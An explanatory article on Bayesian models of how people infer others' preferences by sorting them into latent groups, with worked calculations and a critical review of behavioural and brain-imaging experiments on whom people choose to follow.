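# Learning what others want by assuming that people fall into groups

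## Why a learner might assume that people come in types

Preference inference is the task of working out what someone wants from what they do. Psychologists study how adults and small children do this, and engineers build software that does it by learning from human choices. The learner usually has little evidence, and may have seen the person make only one choice or none. A learner can make up for this by assuming that people come in types and that members of a type want similar things. The learner can then use what it knows about some members of a type to infer what another member wants, even if it has barely seen that person.

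A traveller eating in a country whose food they have never tried may not recognise anything on the menu. They could try the dishes one by one, which is slow and sometimes unpleasant, or they could copy another diner. In a similar example from Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas (2023), in *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity*, the traveller has a friend at the meal who knows the cuisine and has usually shared their tastes, so copying the friend's order is an easy decision. The decision is much harder if all the other diners are strangers. Taylor-Davies and colleagues propose that people can still choose well which stranger to copy, without direct evidence that any of them shares their tastes, because people sort others into types and use the type to infer what they have not seen.

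A learner choosing whom to copy should consider what other people want as well as what they know. *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2025) gives the example of a vegan, who gains little by copying a committed carnivore who knows the restaurant better. In the paper's model, a learner faces several demonstrators, agents whose choices the learner can watch and copy. Copying is more useful when the demonstrator is good at getting what they want, and when what they want is close to what the learner wants. If all the demonstrators are equally competent, the learner should copy the one with the most similar preferences, but the learner cannot see preferences directly.

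### From preferences to choices, and back

A utility function (a reward function in some papers) is the set of values that an agent assigns to outcomes. An agent is aligned with the learner if their utility functions match on the choice at hand, even if they differ on everything else.

To get from utilities to behaviour, much of the work in this area uses the softmax rule, which also goes by the names Boltzmann and logit. The probability that an agent picks an option is proportional to exp(βU), where U is the option's utility and β sets how reliably the agent picks the better option. Dividing each option's exp(βU) by the sum over all the options turns these numbers into probabilities. Suppose one dish is worth 2 to a diner and another is worth 1. With β at 1 the diner orders the better dish 73% of the time, with β at 3 they order it 95% of the time, and with β at 0 they might as well toss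 a coin. (Some papers divide U by a temperature instead, so that a larger number there means noisier choices.)

An observer has to use the rule in reverse, inferring utilities from choices, and can do this with Bayes' rule. The probability of a utility function given a choice is proportional to the probability of the choice given that utility function, times the prior, which is the probability the observer gave that utility function before seeing the choice. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, work through a small case. Someone takes candy X and leaves candies A and B. Each candy is worth either 1 or 2 to the chooser, and before the choice the observer gives each one a 40% chance of being worth 2. With β set to 1, and averaging over the possible values of A and B, a chooser takes X about 46% of the time if it is worth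 2 to them and about 25% of the time if it is worth 1. Weighting those figures by the prior raises the probability that X is worth 2 from 40% to 55.6%.

That is a small rise, even though it comes from an informative choice. Other choices are less informative. For example, someone who takes a bag holding X and three other candies over a bag holding just one candy would probably do the same whatever they thought of X.

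Jern and colleagues asked 85 undergraduates to rank 47 such choices. Half ranked choices between candies by how strongly each suggested a liking for candy X, and the rest ranked choices between electric shocks by how strongly each suggested a tolerance for shock X. The model's order had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the average human order for candies, and of 0.90 or 0.93 for shocks, depending on the version of the model. A simpler model, based only on how probable the choice would be if X were the favourite, did much worse, with a correlation of −0.51 for candies, because it ignored every other reason for making the same choice. In a later experiment, participants did not expect choosers to be perfect maximisers, which fits the noise in the softmax rule.

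So the inference from choices to preferences is fairly well supported, at least for simple choices on cards. Real choices are harder to interpret because, as Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman point out, people hold false beliefs, plan badly and choose inconsistently over time. If a diner orders a spicy stew believing it is mild, an observer who assumes near-optimal choice will wrongly conclude that the diner likes chilli.

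The assumption that people come in types is part of the learner's prior. Jern and colleagues gave every candy the same prior because their participants knew nothing about the candies or the choosers. Outside the laboratory, an observer rarely knows that little. They have met other people and have to decide how much to infer from them about someone new.

### Alike, unrelated, or alike within a type

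An inductive bias is what a learner assumes before it gets any data, and it determines how the learner generalises beyond that data. The relevant bias here is an assumption about how one person's preferences relate to another's.

A learner could assume that everyone wants the same things. This is nearly right for some preferences, and Taylor-Davies and colleagues give the examples of avoiding pain and looking for food when hungry. A learner could also assume that other people want whatever the learner wants, and adults do this to some extent. Tarantola, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), in *Prior preferences beneficially influence social and non-social learning*, found that participants used their own preferences as a prior when they learned someone else's. Rodríguez Aramendía and Kaplan (2026), in *The emergence of egocentric biases when comparing others*, found that participants anchored on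 themselves when they judged a stranger's preferences, whether they had learned about the stranger by comparison with an individual or with a group. There is some justification for this, because a person's own tastes are a sample of one when they know nothing else about a population.

At the other extreme, a learner could treat people as unrelated and infer nothing about one person from another. *The Evolution of Facultative Conformity Based on Similarity* (Efferson, Lalive and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which participants did something close to this. They had to decide which of two behaviours would pay, and they could see other people's choices but not whether the same behaviour was best for those people. They ignored the choices, although they could have assumed that the same behaviour was best for most people. The experiment is only a rough parallel, because it dealt in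 payoffs rather than tastes. Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas call complete unrelatedness implausible, because evolution and culture shape many people's preferences at once.

A learner who thinks people are unrelated can still keep a tally of who agrees with them. Dyadic similarity is how often two people have agreed, computed from that pair alone. It works well with a long record. Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog (2017) ran simulations on a large real dataset about matters of taste and found that experienced individuals, unlike inexperienced ones, could benefit from relying mostly on people who seemed similar to them. The newcomer in the restaurant has no record with anybody, so dyadic similarity gives them no reason to favor one stranger over another.

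The assumption of types lies between these extremes. A latent group, or type, is a set of people whom the learner assumes to have similar preferences, though the learner can't observe the group directly. Gershman and Cikara, in *Social Structure Learning*, describe a learner who uses Bayes' rule to infer such groups from people's choices, with a prior (the Chinese restaurant process) that favours a small number of groups but always allows a new one. Types, unlike dyadic similarity, make third parties relevant. Lau, Gershman and Cikara (2020) explain in *Social structure learning in human anterior insula* that two people may have agreed with the learner equally often, but a third person's choices can still change how the learner should group them.

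Statisticians face the same trade-off when they estimate an average for each of many groups and some groups have little data. Gelman (2016), in *Pooling is relative to the model*, calls the two extremes complete pooling, which lumps all the data together, and no pooling, which estimates each group by itself. In the terms of Gelman and Hill's *Data Analysis Using Regression and Multilevel/Hierarchical Models*, these extremes fix the variance between groups at zero and infinity, respectively. Partial pooling uses a value in between. A learner can use it to estimate one person's preferences from that person's choices and those of others in the same population or group. Instead of fixing the amount in advance, the learner can use the data to learn how much to borrow from other people, as described in the University of Toronto lecture notes *Hierarchical (Multilevel) Models*.

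Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas argue that most people's utility functions probably lie close to one of a few common ones. This is a guess about the world, which they did not measure. If it is right, assigning a stranger to the nearest common function should take far less data than working out the stranger's utilities from scratch. In support, the 2025 paper adds that some groups form around a shared taste, as musical subcultures and hobby clubs do, and that members of other groups may become more alike over time.

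### What it is worth to know the type

A small example shows how much a type can help. Suppose a number measures how much someone likes spicy food, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1 across the population. There are many types, each with its own average, and the variance within a type is only 0.25. Differences between the types' averages account for the other 0.75, and all the distributions are bell-shaped. The learner gets noisy observations of a person's taste, each with a noise variance of 4, so one observation is a poor guide.

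A learner who starts with a variance of v and makes n observations ends up with an expected squared error of 1/(1/v + n/4). The starting variance is 1 for a learner who knows the population but not the person's type, and 0.25 for one who also knows the type. The table also includes a learner who thinks everyone is alike and always guesses the population average, and one who thinks people are unrelated and uses only the observations of this person.

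| What the learner uses | No observations | One observation | Forty observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The population average only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| This person's observations only | no estimate | 4 | 0.10 |
| Observations and the population | 1 | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| Observations and the person's type | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.07 |

Knowing a person's type helps most when the person is new to the learner. With no observations, it cuts the error by three quarters. After one observation, the error is 0.24 with the type and 0.80 without it. After forty, the gap has nearly closed, and even a learner that uses no data from other people does fine.

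The benefit of knowing someone's type depends heavily on the variance within the type being as low as 0.25. If it were 0.9, people of the same type would differ almost as much as people in general, and knowing the type would reduce the error after one observation only from 0.80 to 0.73. Whether types help is partly an empirical question about how tightly real preferences cluster, and the answer may differ between food and politics.

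### What it costs to get the type wrong

The bottom row of the table also depends on the learner having the right type. Suppose there are two equally common types, with averages of +0.87 and −0.87. The variance within each is still 0.25, and the variance across the whole population is still 1. If a learner who has observed nothing assigns a stranger to the correct type, the expected squared error is 0.25. If the stranger belongs to the other type, the guess is off by the distance between the averages, about 1.73. Squaring that gives 3, and the variance within the type adds 0.25, so the expected squared error is 3.25. If the learner ignored types altogether, it would be 1.

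If the learner picks the right type with probability p, committing to it gives an average error of 0.25p + 3.25(1 − p). This is below 1 only when p is greater than 0.75. A learner who is right about people's types 70% of the time would therefore do better to ignore types and guess the population average.

The error from assuming a wrong type also shrinks slowly. A learner who keeps the wrong type and interprets each new observation in light of it still has an error of 2.89 after one observation and about 0.32 after forty. The latter is more than three times the error of a learner who never used types.

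Guessing the stranger's type from a single observation doesn't help much either. With this much noise, a guess based on the sign of one observation is right only about 66% of the time. A learner who then adopts that type's average has an error of roughly 1.1, compared with 0.80 for a learner who uses the same observation and ignores types. To gain much from types this early, the learner needs other evidence of the stranger's type, such as agreement with people the learner already knows, or a visible marker.

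Most of the error here comes from committing fully to one type, which a Bayesian learner does not do. In the model of Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, the learner works out what the stranger would probably want under each possible type, weights each answer by the probability of that type, and adds them up. In the example, a learner who gives the +0.87 type a 60% probability guesses 0.17, only a little above the population average. At 90%, the guess is 0.69.

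If the probabilities are correct, the expected error of this averaged guess is 0.25 + 3p(1 − p). It equals 1 when the learner has no idea (p = 0.5) and is lower for any other p. At 60% it is 0.97, compared with 1.45 for committing to the more likely type. At 90% the difference is small, 0.52 compared with 0.55. So a learner who averages does no worse, in expectation, than one who ignores types, and the 75% threshold does not apply.

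The condition that the probabilities be correct matters because averaging protects against uncertainty the learner recognizes, but not against overconfidence. If a learner is 90% sure of every assignment but right only half the time, their averaged guess has an error of 1.48, compared with 1 if they had ignored types.

A learner who ignores types might also make a milder mistake in their prior, by assuming that people's tastes vary less than they do. This mistake adds fairly little error. In the example, a learner who centres their guess on the right population average but believes the variance is 0.25 when it is really 1 has an error of 0.90 after one observation, compared with 0.80 under a correct prior.

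## Following other people's choices: the clustering model and its first tests

The learner in the spicy-food example already knew that there were two types of people and what each type liked, so it only had to work out which type the stranger belonged to. People in a real restaurant don't start with a list of types, so they have to infer from the choices they see how many types there are, who belongs to each, and which one they belong to themselves.

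In 2017 Gershman, Pouncy and Gweon published a model of how people might learn what others want by assuming that people fall into groups, with five experiments on whose choices people follow. Gershman and Cikara describe the model as an adaptation of Bayesian models of non-social learning, such as models of how people sort objects into categories. The social version also has to place the learner in a group. A person can sort plants into fruits and vegetables without belonging to either category, as Lau points out in *Reframing Social Categorisation as Latent Structure Learning for Understanding Political Behaviour*, but nobody can sort others into "us" and "them" without deciding which group they are in themselves.

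The model uses only people's choices. The learner looks for people who choose alike and expects them to keep doing so. The model has no utility functions and no softmax rule, so the learner never estimates how much anyone values a dish or a film. This makes the inference much simpler than the one about candies, but the model doesn't explain why the members of a group agree.

### The prior: a restaurant with unlimited tables

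A partition divides people into groups so that everyone is in exactly one group. There are five possible partitions of three people, 15 of four, and 115,975 of ten. The prior has to give each partition a probability.

The model takes its prior from the Chinese restaurant process, in which customers enter a restaurant with unlimited tables one at a time, and each table represents a group. If n people are already seated and n_k of them are at table k, the next customer joins table k with probability n_k/(n + α) and takes an empty table with probability α/(n + α), where α is the concentration parameter. Customers are therefore more likely to join tables with more people, and a larger α makes them more likely to start a new one.

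When α = 1, the second customer joins the first with probability 1/2. If they sit together, the third joins them with probability 2/3, so the prior probability that all three share a table is 1/3. The other four partitions each have prior probability 1/6. These probabilities don't depend on the order in which people arrive. For example, you and Ann might share a table while Dan sits alone. If Dan arrives last, Ann joins you (1/2) and Dan takes a new table (1/3), which gives 1/6. If Dan arrives first, you take a new table (1/2) and Ann joins you (1/3), which also gives 1/6.

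Large tables attract more customers, so the prior favours a few large groups. With α = 1, the expected number of groups is about 3 for ten people and only about 5 for a hundred. With α = 5, it is about 6 for ten people and 16 for a hundred. Everyone sits alone as α approaches infinity and together as it approaches zero.

Some clustering methods need the number of groups in advance, but people rarely walk into a room expecting a particular number, as Lau, Gershman and Cikara remark in *Social structure learning in human anterior insula*. Under the Chinese restaurant process, the number of groups depends on the data instead. The process also doesn't require an out-group. Lau notes that if everyone chooses identically, the most probable partition puts everyone in the learner's own group.

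The prior can also include what the learner knows from past experience. Gershman and Cikara suggest that familiar groupings, such as those by age or gender, have a high prior probability because people encounter them often. This might explain why people rely on these groupings even when the choices they observe support finer ones.

### The likelihood: what one agreement is worth

The learner now needs to know how probable the observed choices are under each partition. This probability, called the likelihood, is higher when people in the same group made more similar choices.

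Suppose each item is a choice between two films. For each item, each group has its own probability θ that a member picks the first film. The learner doesn't know θ and gives it a Beta(½,½) prior, a U-shaped distribution with most of its weight near 0 and 1. In other words, the learner expects most groups to lean strongly towards one film, but doesn't know which one. The learner then averages over all the values that θ could take. (With more than two options per item, the same calculation uses a Dirichlet prior, which is the Beta prior's counterpart for several options.)

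If two people are in different groups, each picks a given film with probability 1/2, and their choices are independent, so both pick the first film with probability 1/4. If they are in the same group, that probability is the average of θ², which is 3/8 under this prior. One agreement therefore multiplies the odds that they share a group by (3/8)/(1/4) = 1.5. The probability that only the first person picks the first film is 1/4 if they are in different groups and the average of θ(1 − θ), which is 1/8, if they are in the same group. One disagreement therefore multiplies the odds by 0.5.

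A disagreement changes the odds that two people belong to the same group more than an agreement does, so one of each multiplies the odds by 0.75. Under these assumptions, members of the same group agree on 75% of items, while unrelated people agree on 50% by chance, so agreeing only half the time is evidence that two people are unrelated. A pair has to agree on about 63% of items for the odds to stay the same.

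The size of these steps depends on the Beta prior, because a learner who expects groups to have weak leanings learns less from each choice. Under a uniform prior, which treats every θ as equally likely, an agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.33 and a disagreement by 0.67.

### Ann, Dan and Eve

Suppose you and Ann made the same choices on three items, and Ann and Dan made the same choices on three others that you have never considered. You and Dan have no items in common to compare, so dyadic similarity provides no information about him, just as it provided none about the strangers in the restaurant.

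In the clustering model, your three agreements with Ann multiply the likelihood of any partition that groups you with Ann by 1.5³, or about 3.4, relative to the partition in which everyone is alone. Dan's three agreements with Ann do the same for any partition that groups Dan with Ann. If all three of you are together, both factors apply, which multiplies the likelihood by about 11.4. To get the posterior, the learner multiplies each partition's relative likelihood by its prior probability and rescales the results to add up to 1.

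If Eve, who disagreed with Ann on all three of those items, takes Dan's place, a partition that puts Ann and Eve together gets a factor of 0.5³, or 0.125. The table gives both cases, with α = 1.

| Partition | Prior | Factor, Dan | Posterior, Dan | Factor, Eve | Posterior, Eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three together | 0.33 | 11.39 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| You and Ann together, Dan/Eve alone | 0.17 | 3.38 | 0.11 | 3.38 | 0.53 |
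| Ann and Dan/Eve together, you alone | 0.17 | 3.38 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| You and Dan/Eve together, Ann alone | 0.17 | 1 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.16 |
| Everyone alone | 0.17 | 1 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.16 |

You and Dan share a group in the first and fourth rows. Their probabilities add up to 0.75, up from 0.50 before anyone chose anything. For Eve, the same two rows add up to 0.29.

Your agreements with Ann account for part of the rise in the probability that you share a group with Dan. They raise it to 0.59 before he has chosen anything, because they make it likely that you and Ann share a group, and under the prior a newcomer is more likely to join a larger group. Dan's own agreements with Ann then raise it to 0.75. A learner using this prior therefore trusts strangers a little more whenever it finds someone who agrees with it, which may or may not be true of people.

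How readily the learner groups people together depends on the concentration parameter, α. With α = 5, the probability that you and Dan are in the same group starts at 0.17, and the same choices raise it to only 0.32. The most probable partition is then the one in which everyone is alone, at 0.29, followed by the one with all three together, at 0.26. A learner who expects many small groups needs more evidence to put people together. The right value of α depends on how varied people are, and a learner can estimate it from experience. The 2017 paper uses such learning to explain a change in what infants assume about other people's preferences.

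### From groups to a choice

Suppose that Dan picks one of two new films and you know nothing else about either. If you and Dan share a group, you would prefer his film with probability 0.75. If you don't, his choice is no evidence about your preference, and the probability is 0.5. Weighting these by the probability that you and Dan share a group gives a 0.69 probability that you would prefer his film. If Eve picks the film instead, the probability is 0.57.

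This is the averaging described in the previous section, applied to partitions. If you used only the most probable partition, you would assign probabilities of 0.75 for Dan and 0.50 for Eve, and be too sure about both.

Eve disagreed on everything with Ann, the one person who always agreed with you, yet Eve's choice of a film still counts slightly in its favour. The model treats the leanings of different groups as independent, so the choices of someone outside your group are uninformative and can never show you what to avoid. This loses information when there are only two options per item, because if Eve reliably picks the film that Ann rejects, and Ann reliably likes what you like, you should choose the film Eve rejects. Real groups sometimes define themselves against each other, and a learner would need a different model to use this, one in which a group's leaning can predict the opposite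 leaning in another.

The experiments on the model mostly avoid this problem by asking participants which of two people they would rather follow. In the version that Lau describes, two people have each picked a different option, and the participant has to take one of the two without being told what either option is. Participants therefore can't judge the options by their own tastes and have only a record of what everyone chose before.

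The researchers predict the decision by comparing how likely the participant is to share a group with each of the two people. A participant who follows the model exactly would choose each person in proportion to the probability of sharing a group with them.

### Experiment 1: when both accounts agree

The first of the five experiments reproduced the well-known finding that people more readily follow someone whose past choices resemble their own. The clustering model and dyadic similarity both predict this, so the result doesn't favor either account.

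A single pair of people shows why. In *Social structure learning in human anterior insula*, Lau, Gershman and Cikara start dyadic similarity at 0.5 and update it after each item. After k agreements on n items, it is (k + 1)/(n + 2). The table compares this with the probability that the two share a group after six items, with α = 1 and no one else included.

| Agreements out of six | Dyadic similarity | Probability of a shared group |
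|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

Both columns fall steadily from top to bottom, so a participant who uses either one will prefer someone who agreed five times to someone who agreed twice. An experimenter who sees only that preference cannot tell which column the participant used.

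With more data, dyadic similarity settles on the pair's true rate of agreement, while the probability of a shared group moves towards 0 or 1 because it measures confidence about whether the two people share a group. If a pair agreed on 40 of 60 items instead of 4 of 6, dyadic similarity would rise only from 0.63 to 0.66, but the probability of a shared group would rise from 0.56 to 0.91. In principle, an experiment could use very long records to distinguish the two measures, but Gershman, Pouncy and Gweon brought in other people instead.

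### Experiments 2 to 5: equal overlap, different groups

In Experiments 2 to 5, the people a participant could follow had all agreed with the participant equally often, so dyadic similarity gives no reason to prefer one over another. The experimenters varied only the group structure that everyone's choices implied.

Lau explains the logic with three people, A, B and C. A and B have agreed with the participant equally often, but C agrees more with B than with A. If C also agrees with the participant most of the time, the most likely group contains the participant, B and C, so the participant should follow B. If C mostly disagrees with the participant, the most likely group contains B and C but not the participant, so the participant should lean towards A.

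We should check that the model makes this prediction, because a difficulty is missing from the verbal argument. The participant, B and C don't form a neat cluster when C agrees with both of the others but B agrees with the participant only half the time. A test in *Social structure learning in human anterior insula* used eight items. A and B each agree with the participant on four items and never agree with each other. C agrees with B on five items, with A on three, and with the participant on either seven or one.

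Four people make 15 partitions. The learner can't simply multiply pairwise factors here, because everyone chooses on every item. Three people in one group who all agree on an item get a factor of 2.5, for instance, and not 1.5³, since the third agreement is partly redundant once two people have revealed the group's leaning. With the same Beta(½,½) prior as before, the calculation gives:

| | C agrees with the participant on 7 of 8 | C agrees with the participant on 1 of 8 |
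|---|---|---|
| Dyadic similarity to A and to B | 0.50 each | 0.50 each |
| Probability of sharing a group with A (α = 1) | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Probability of sharing a group with B (α = 1) | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Predicted share of choices for B (α = 1) | 76% | 39% |
| Predicted share of choices for B (α = 5) | 69% | 47% |

As predicted, C's choices reverse the participant's preference. The probabilities of sharing a group with A or B are all low, because agreeing on half the items is evidence against a shared group, but the decision depends only on which probability is higher. A larger α shrinks the effect without changing its direction, because a learner who expects many small groups gives less weight to any particular group.

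A preference for the more popular person can't produce a difference between the two columns. B has more support than A, but C sides with B on five of the eight items in both columns, so this preference would push participants towards B equally in each.

The results of Experiments 2 to 5 supported the clustering model. When people had agreed with a participant equally often, the participant's choice between them still depended on the group structure, which no account based on dyadic similarity alone can explain. Lau reports the effect for film preferences as well as political issues, so it doesn't depend on people thinking in terms of parties.

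The size of the effect is much less certain. Lau, Gershman and Cikara used the counts in the table with 333 participants, who each made six such choices about political issues, and found almost no difference between the two conditions. The log-odds of choosing B were 0.02 higher when C mostly agreed with the participant (95% confidence interval −0.16 to 0.21). Taken at face value, the shares in the table imply a difference of about 1.6 with α = 1 and 0.9 with α = 5. Participants who follow the groups less consistently would show a smaller difference, but inconsistency probably doesn't explain such a large gap. The researchers suggest that participants had too little time and practice, or that C's behaviour was too obvious. They found a small effect when they looked only at the last choice, and C's agreement also mattered among 42 of the participants who later did a version of the task in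 a brain scanner.

It seems that a third person can change whom people follow, but less strongly and less reliably than if people were ideal clustering learners.

### What else could produce the effect

Equating the overlap rules out the view that people track only their own record with each person, but it doesn't show that they represent groups. A participant could also favour B when C agrees with them by comparing how two people relate to everyone else, which needs correlations but no groups.

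The design also provides little evidence for the particular prior. The Chinese restaurant process is convenient, but many other priors that allow people to share groups would also favour B in the first column and A in the second. To show that people expect a few large groups and always leave room for a new one, an experimenter would have to vary the number and size of the groups and check whether people's choices change as the prior predicts. The example of Ann and Dan suggests one such test. If people use this prior, learning that they agree with Ann should make them slightly more willing to follow a newcomer who has not chosen anything yet.

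Participants might also think that members of a group share good judgment rather than similar tastes. A participant who thinks some films are simply better than others might take C's agreement with them as a sign that C is a good judge, and then trust B because B often agrees with C. The clustering model can't distinguish this from grouping people by taste, because it contains only choices. An experiment to distinguish the two would need options on which people plainly want different things, or demonstrators whose competence the participant already knows.

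The model also simplifies real life by putting each person in a single group in any one partition, when someone might share your taste in music and hate your politics. Gershman and Cikara acknowledge this and point to a model by Shafto and colleagues that sorts the same examples into several sets of categories at once, which someone could extend to people. Without that extension, the experimenter has to decide which choices belong together. This is safe when a participant learns about eight films and then chooses a ninth, but the model would use agreement about films in the same way to predict choices of restaurants, for which it is a poor guide.

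People also probably don't carry out the full calculation. With ten people, they would have to weigh 115,975 ways of dividing them into groups after every choice. The model describes what an ideal learner would conclude, and people may come close by considering one or two plausible groupings and revising them when someone does something unexpected. In small experiments, with three other people and eight items, this shortcut could be very hard to distinguish from the full calculation.

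The most important limit on the claim that people choose whom to copy through inferred types comes from the design of Experiments 2 to 5. Participants had direct evidence about two people, who had agreed with them equally often, and used the rest of the group to break the tie. Dan's case is harder because you have never agreed or disagreed with him about anything. The model predicts that you will still follow him over Eve, but these experiments can't show whether people would.

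## Choosing political allies, with and without group labels

Participants who followed B's choice of film might only have thought that B was a good judge of films. This explanation is a little less likely for politics, because most people probably attribute disagreements about the death penalty to different values as well as bad judgment. *Discovering social groups via latent structure learning* (Lau, Pouncy and colleagues, 2018) moved the test to political issues, with four experiments on how people work out group boundaries and whether the inferred groups still matter when visible labels contradict them.

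In the task Lau describes, participants answered yes or no to a political question, such as whether genetically modified food should carry a label. They then guessed how each of three people, A, B and C, had answered it and found out whether they were right. After several questions, they had to side with A or B on an undisclosed issue. As in the previous section's design, A and B had agreed with the participant equally often, and C was closer to B.

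As the clustering model predicts, participants sided with B more often when C mostly agreed with them than when C mostly disagreed.

Participants might have done this without inferring new groups. They could have noticed, for example, that B and C sounded like Democrats and relied on what they already knew about Democrats. The second experiment makes this explanation less likely, because it included people whose answers mixed left-wing and right-wing positions, and C's answers still affected whom participants chose.

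Three of the four researchers later called this a small behavioral effect, and it was nearly absent in their sample of 333.

### What people think of their allies

Participants also rated someone as more competent, moral and likeable when the choices put that person in the participant's own inferred group than when they put the same person in a different one.

The ratings of B are the most informative. Participants might rate C highly just because C agreed with them on most issues, but B agreed with them equally often in both conditions. If participants rate B as more moral when C is on their side, they must be using information about how B relates to C.

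The competence ratings bring back the possibility that participants sided with B because they trusted B's judgment. But the ratings could also come from a general warmth towards B rather than a separate judgment about competence.

### When the labels point the other way

In the last experiment, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of two coloured teams. Whenever the participant had to choose between A and B, coloured boxes showed that A was on the participant's team and B was on the other. A participant who used only the colours would therefore have sided with A every time.

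Participants didn't do this, and C's answers still affected their choices. When the inferred group contained the participant and B, they chose B about half the time, despite B's colour. When the inferred group left the participant out, the colours and the choices both favoured A, and participants sided with A even more often than in the experiments without colours.

We can reproduce this pattern by treating the colour as one more issue, on which A agrees with the participant and B doesn't. The table adds a colour to the previous section's calculation, in which each person answered eight questions. C has no colour here.

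| Predicted share of choices for B | C agrees with the participant on 7 of 8 | C agrees with the participant on 1 of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No colours (α = 1) | 76% | 39% |
| Colours (α = 1) | 52% | 18% |
| No colours (α = 5) | 69% | 47% |
| Colours (α = 5) | 43% | 23% |

So a team colour that counts for no more than a single political issue is enough to bring an ideal learner close to 50% in the first column. Real participants respond less strongly to C than an ideal learner does, so we can't infer from the table how much weight they gave the colours. But the table shows that they could have combined the colours and the inferred groups in a single calculation.

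Lau suggests representing the teams through the concentration parameter instead, since participants might start out believing that there are just two groups. This doesn't seem sufficient, because the parameter affects how many groups a learner expects but not who belongs to them. On its own, it gives no reason to favour a teammate. Whatever its value, the model still favours B when C mostly agrees with the participant. The model has to include the colours either as evidence, as in the table, or through a prior that favours particular partitions.

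Gershman and Cikara cite the 2018 work as evidence that people may start from visible cues but quickly redraw group boundaries when they see how others behave. The results fit this claim, but the colours were a weak label because they were random and carried no information about anyone's politics. A party badge might be much harder to override. A was also the teammate in every round, so measuring the effect of the colours requires comparing these participants with those in other experiments. An average of 50% could mean that each participant was torn, or that half always followed the colours and the other half always followed the groups.

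The participants who did favour their own team may just have felt some loyalty to it, without inferring anyone's preferences.

### Three things a brain might be tracking

*Social structure learning in human anterior insula* used brain imaging to look for separate signals of dyadic similarity and inferred groups. The researchers compared three quantities that a participant could update after every answer: dyadic similarity, feature similarity over agents and latent structure.

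Feature similarity over agents measures how similarly two people relate to everyone. To compute it for B, the learner lists the participant's dyadic similarity to each person, does the same for B, and correlates the two lists. Each person's similarity to themselves counts as 1. This measure uses information about third parties but doesn't divide people into groups.

The researchers use "latent structure" to mean the clustering model's probability of a shared group. They set α to 2 and didn't fit it to participants' choices.

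It's worth working out what each quantity implies for the choice between A and B, since the design rules out only dyadic similarity. With eight issues, and the same numbers of agreements as before, the values are:

| | A, C agrees on 7 | B, C agrees on 7 | A, C agrees on 1 | B, C agrees on 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyadic similarity | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Feature similarity (correlation) | −0.11 | −0.04 | 0.08 | −0.11 |
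| Latent structure (α = 2) | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

Feature similarity and latent structure both favour B when C mostly agrees with the participant and A when C mostly disagrees, so the basic behavioural finding isn't evidence for groups over feature similarity. A researcher could still try to separate the two accounts by the size of the effect, but would need to know how participants turn each quantity into a choice.

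### The imaging experiment

The researchers recruited 61 people for the scanner and kept 42 after exclusions, mostly for head movement and falling asleep. Each participant completed six rounds, with three new agents and eight new issues per round. The participants came from the behavioural sample of 333 people, but this time they had practised the task and read through the issues beforehand. How often A, B and C agreed with the participant now varied from round to round.

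C's agreement with the participant predicted whether the participant chose B, even after controlling for B's own agreement. The coefficient for C's agreement was 1.32 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 2.35), and its interaction with B's agreement was −0.31, so C mattered less when B agreed with the participant more often. If the regression used raw counts of agreements, as these sizes suggest, 1.32 is the effect of each extra agreement with C only when B never agreed with the participant. When B agreed on four issues, as many as A, each extra agreement with C would raise the log-odds of choosing B by only about 0.09. Going from one agreement to seven would then raise them by 0.56, compared with about 1.3 for an ideal learner with α = 2.

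The few ties between A and B matter most for the argument. A reviewer asked for an analysis of the trials on which dyadic similarity and latent structure make different predictions. Lau, Gershman and Cikara replied that there were only 86, too few to examine brain activity on them separately.

They instead looked for brain regions whose signal rose and fell with each quantity while participants guessed the agents' answers. Dyadic similarity correlated with activity in the pregenual anterior cingulate cortex, a part of the medial prefrontal cortex that is also active when people think about themselves and similar others. Feature similarity correlated with activity there and in four other regions. Latent structure correlated only with activity in a cluster that extended from the right anterior insula, a fold deep in the side of the brain, into the neighbouring frontal cortex.

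The insula cluster overlapped with 44.7% of a cluster from an earlier non-social experiment, in which participants worked out which foods and restaurants were making customers ill. This fits the idea that the brain sorts people using the same mechanisms it uses to sort other things.

Adding the insula signal to the latent structure model also improved its fit to participants' choices (p = 0.021), whereas adding the cingulate signal to the dyadic model did not improve that model's fit (p = 0.217). The researchers took both signals from the moments just before the choice and had located the regions using the earlier guesses, so the analysis wasn't circular. But a significant result in one region and a non-significant result in the other don't establish that the regions differ, which would require a direct comparison.

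### What the correlations can show

The three quantities come from the same answers and are strongly correlated. Averaged across participants, the correlation was 0.86 between dyadic similarity and latent structure, and 0.96 between dyadic and feature similarity. A region that tracked one quantity would therefore appear to track the others too. When the researchers put all three into a single analysis, no region remained significant after statistical correction.

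To deal with this, they compared how well each quantity explained the signal in participants whose data they hadn't used to locate the region. In the insula, the latent structure model had an 82% probability of being the best model for more people in the population than either alternative, against 6% for dyadic similarity and 11% for feature similarity. In the cingulate, the probability was 52% for latent structure and 23% for dyadic similarity, and there was a 68% probability that all three models were equally common. So there's moderate evidence that the insula tracks something closer to latent structure, but no good evidence that the cingulate tracks dyadic similarity in particular.

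The reviewers also wanted the analysis to include the competing quantities together. The researchers answered that a signal probably encodes one or the other, and that in the insula, a model with only latent structure did better than one with both (72% against 28%).

That comparison is inconclusive because it penalises a model for each extra quantity. When two quantities correlate at 0.86, adding the second improves the model's fit only slightly, even if the region tracks both.

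Even a clean separation would reveal little about the algorithm, because someone who kept just one plausible grouping in mind could produce a very similar signal. The insula also responds to many other things, including pain and emotion, so its activity alone doesn't show that a participant is sorting people. The results don't support the Chinese restaurant process in particular either, since they barely changed with different values of α.

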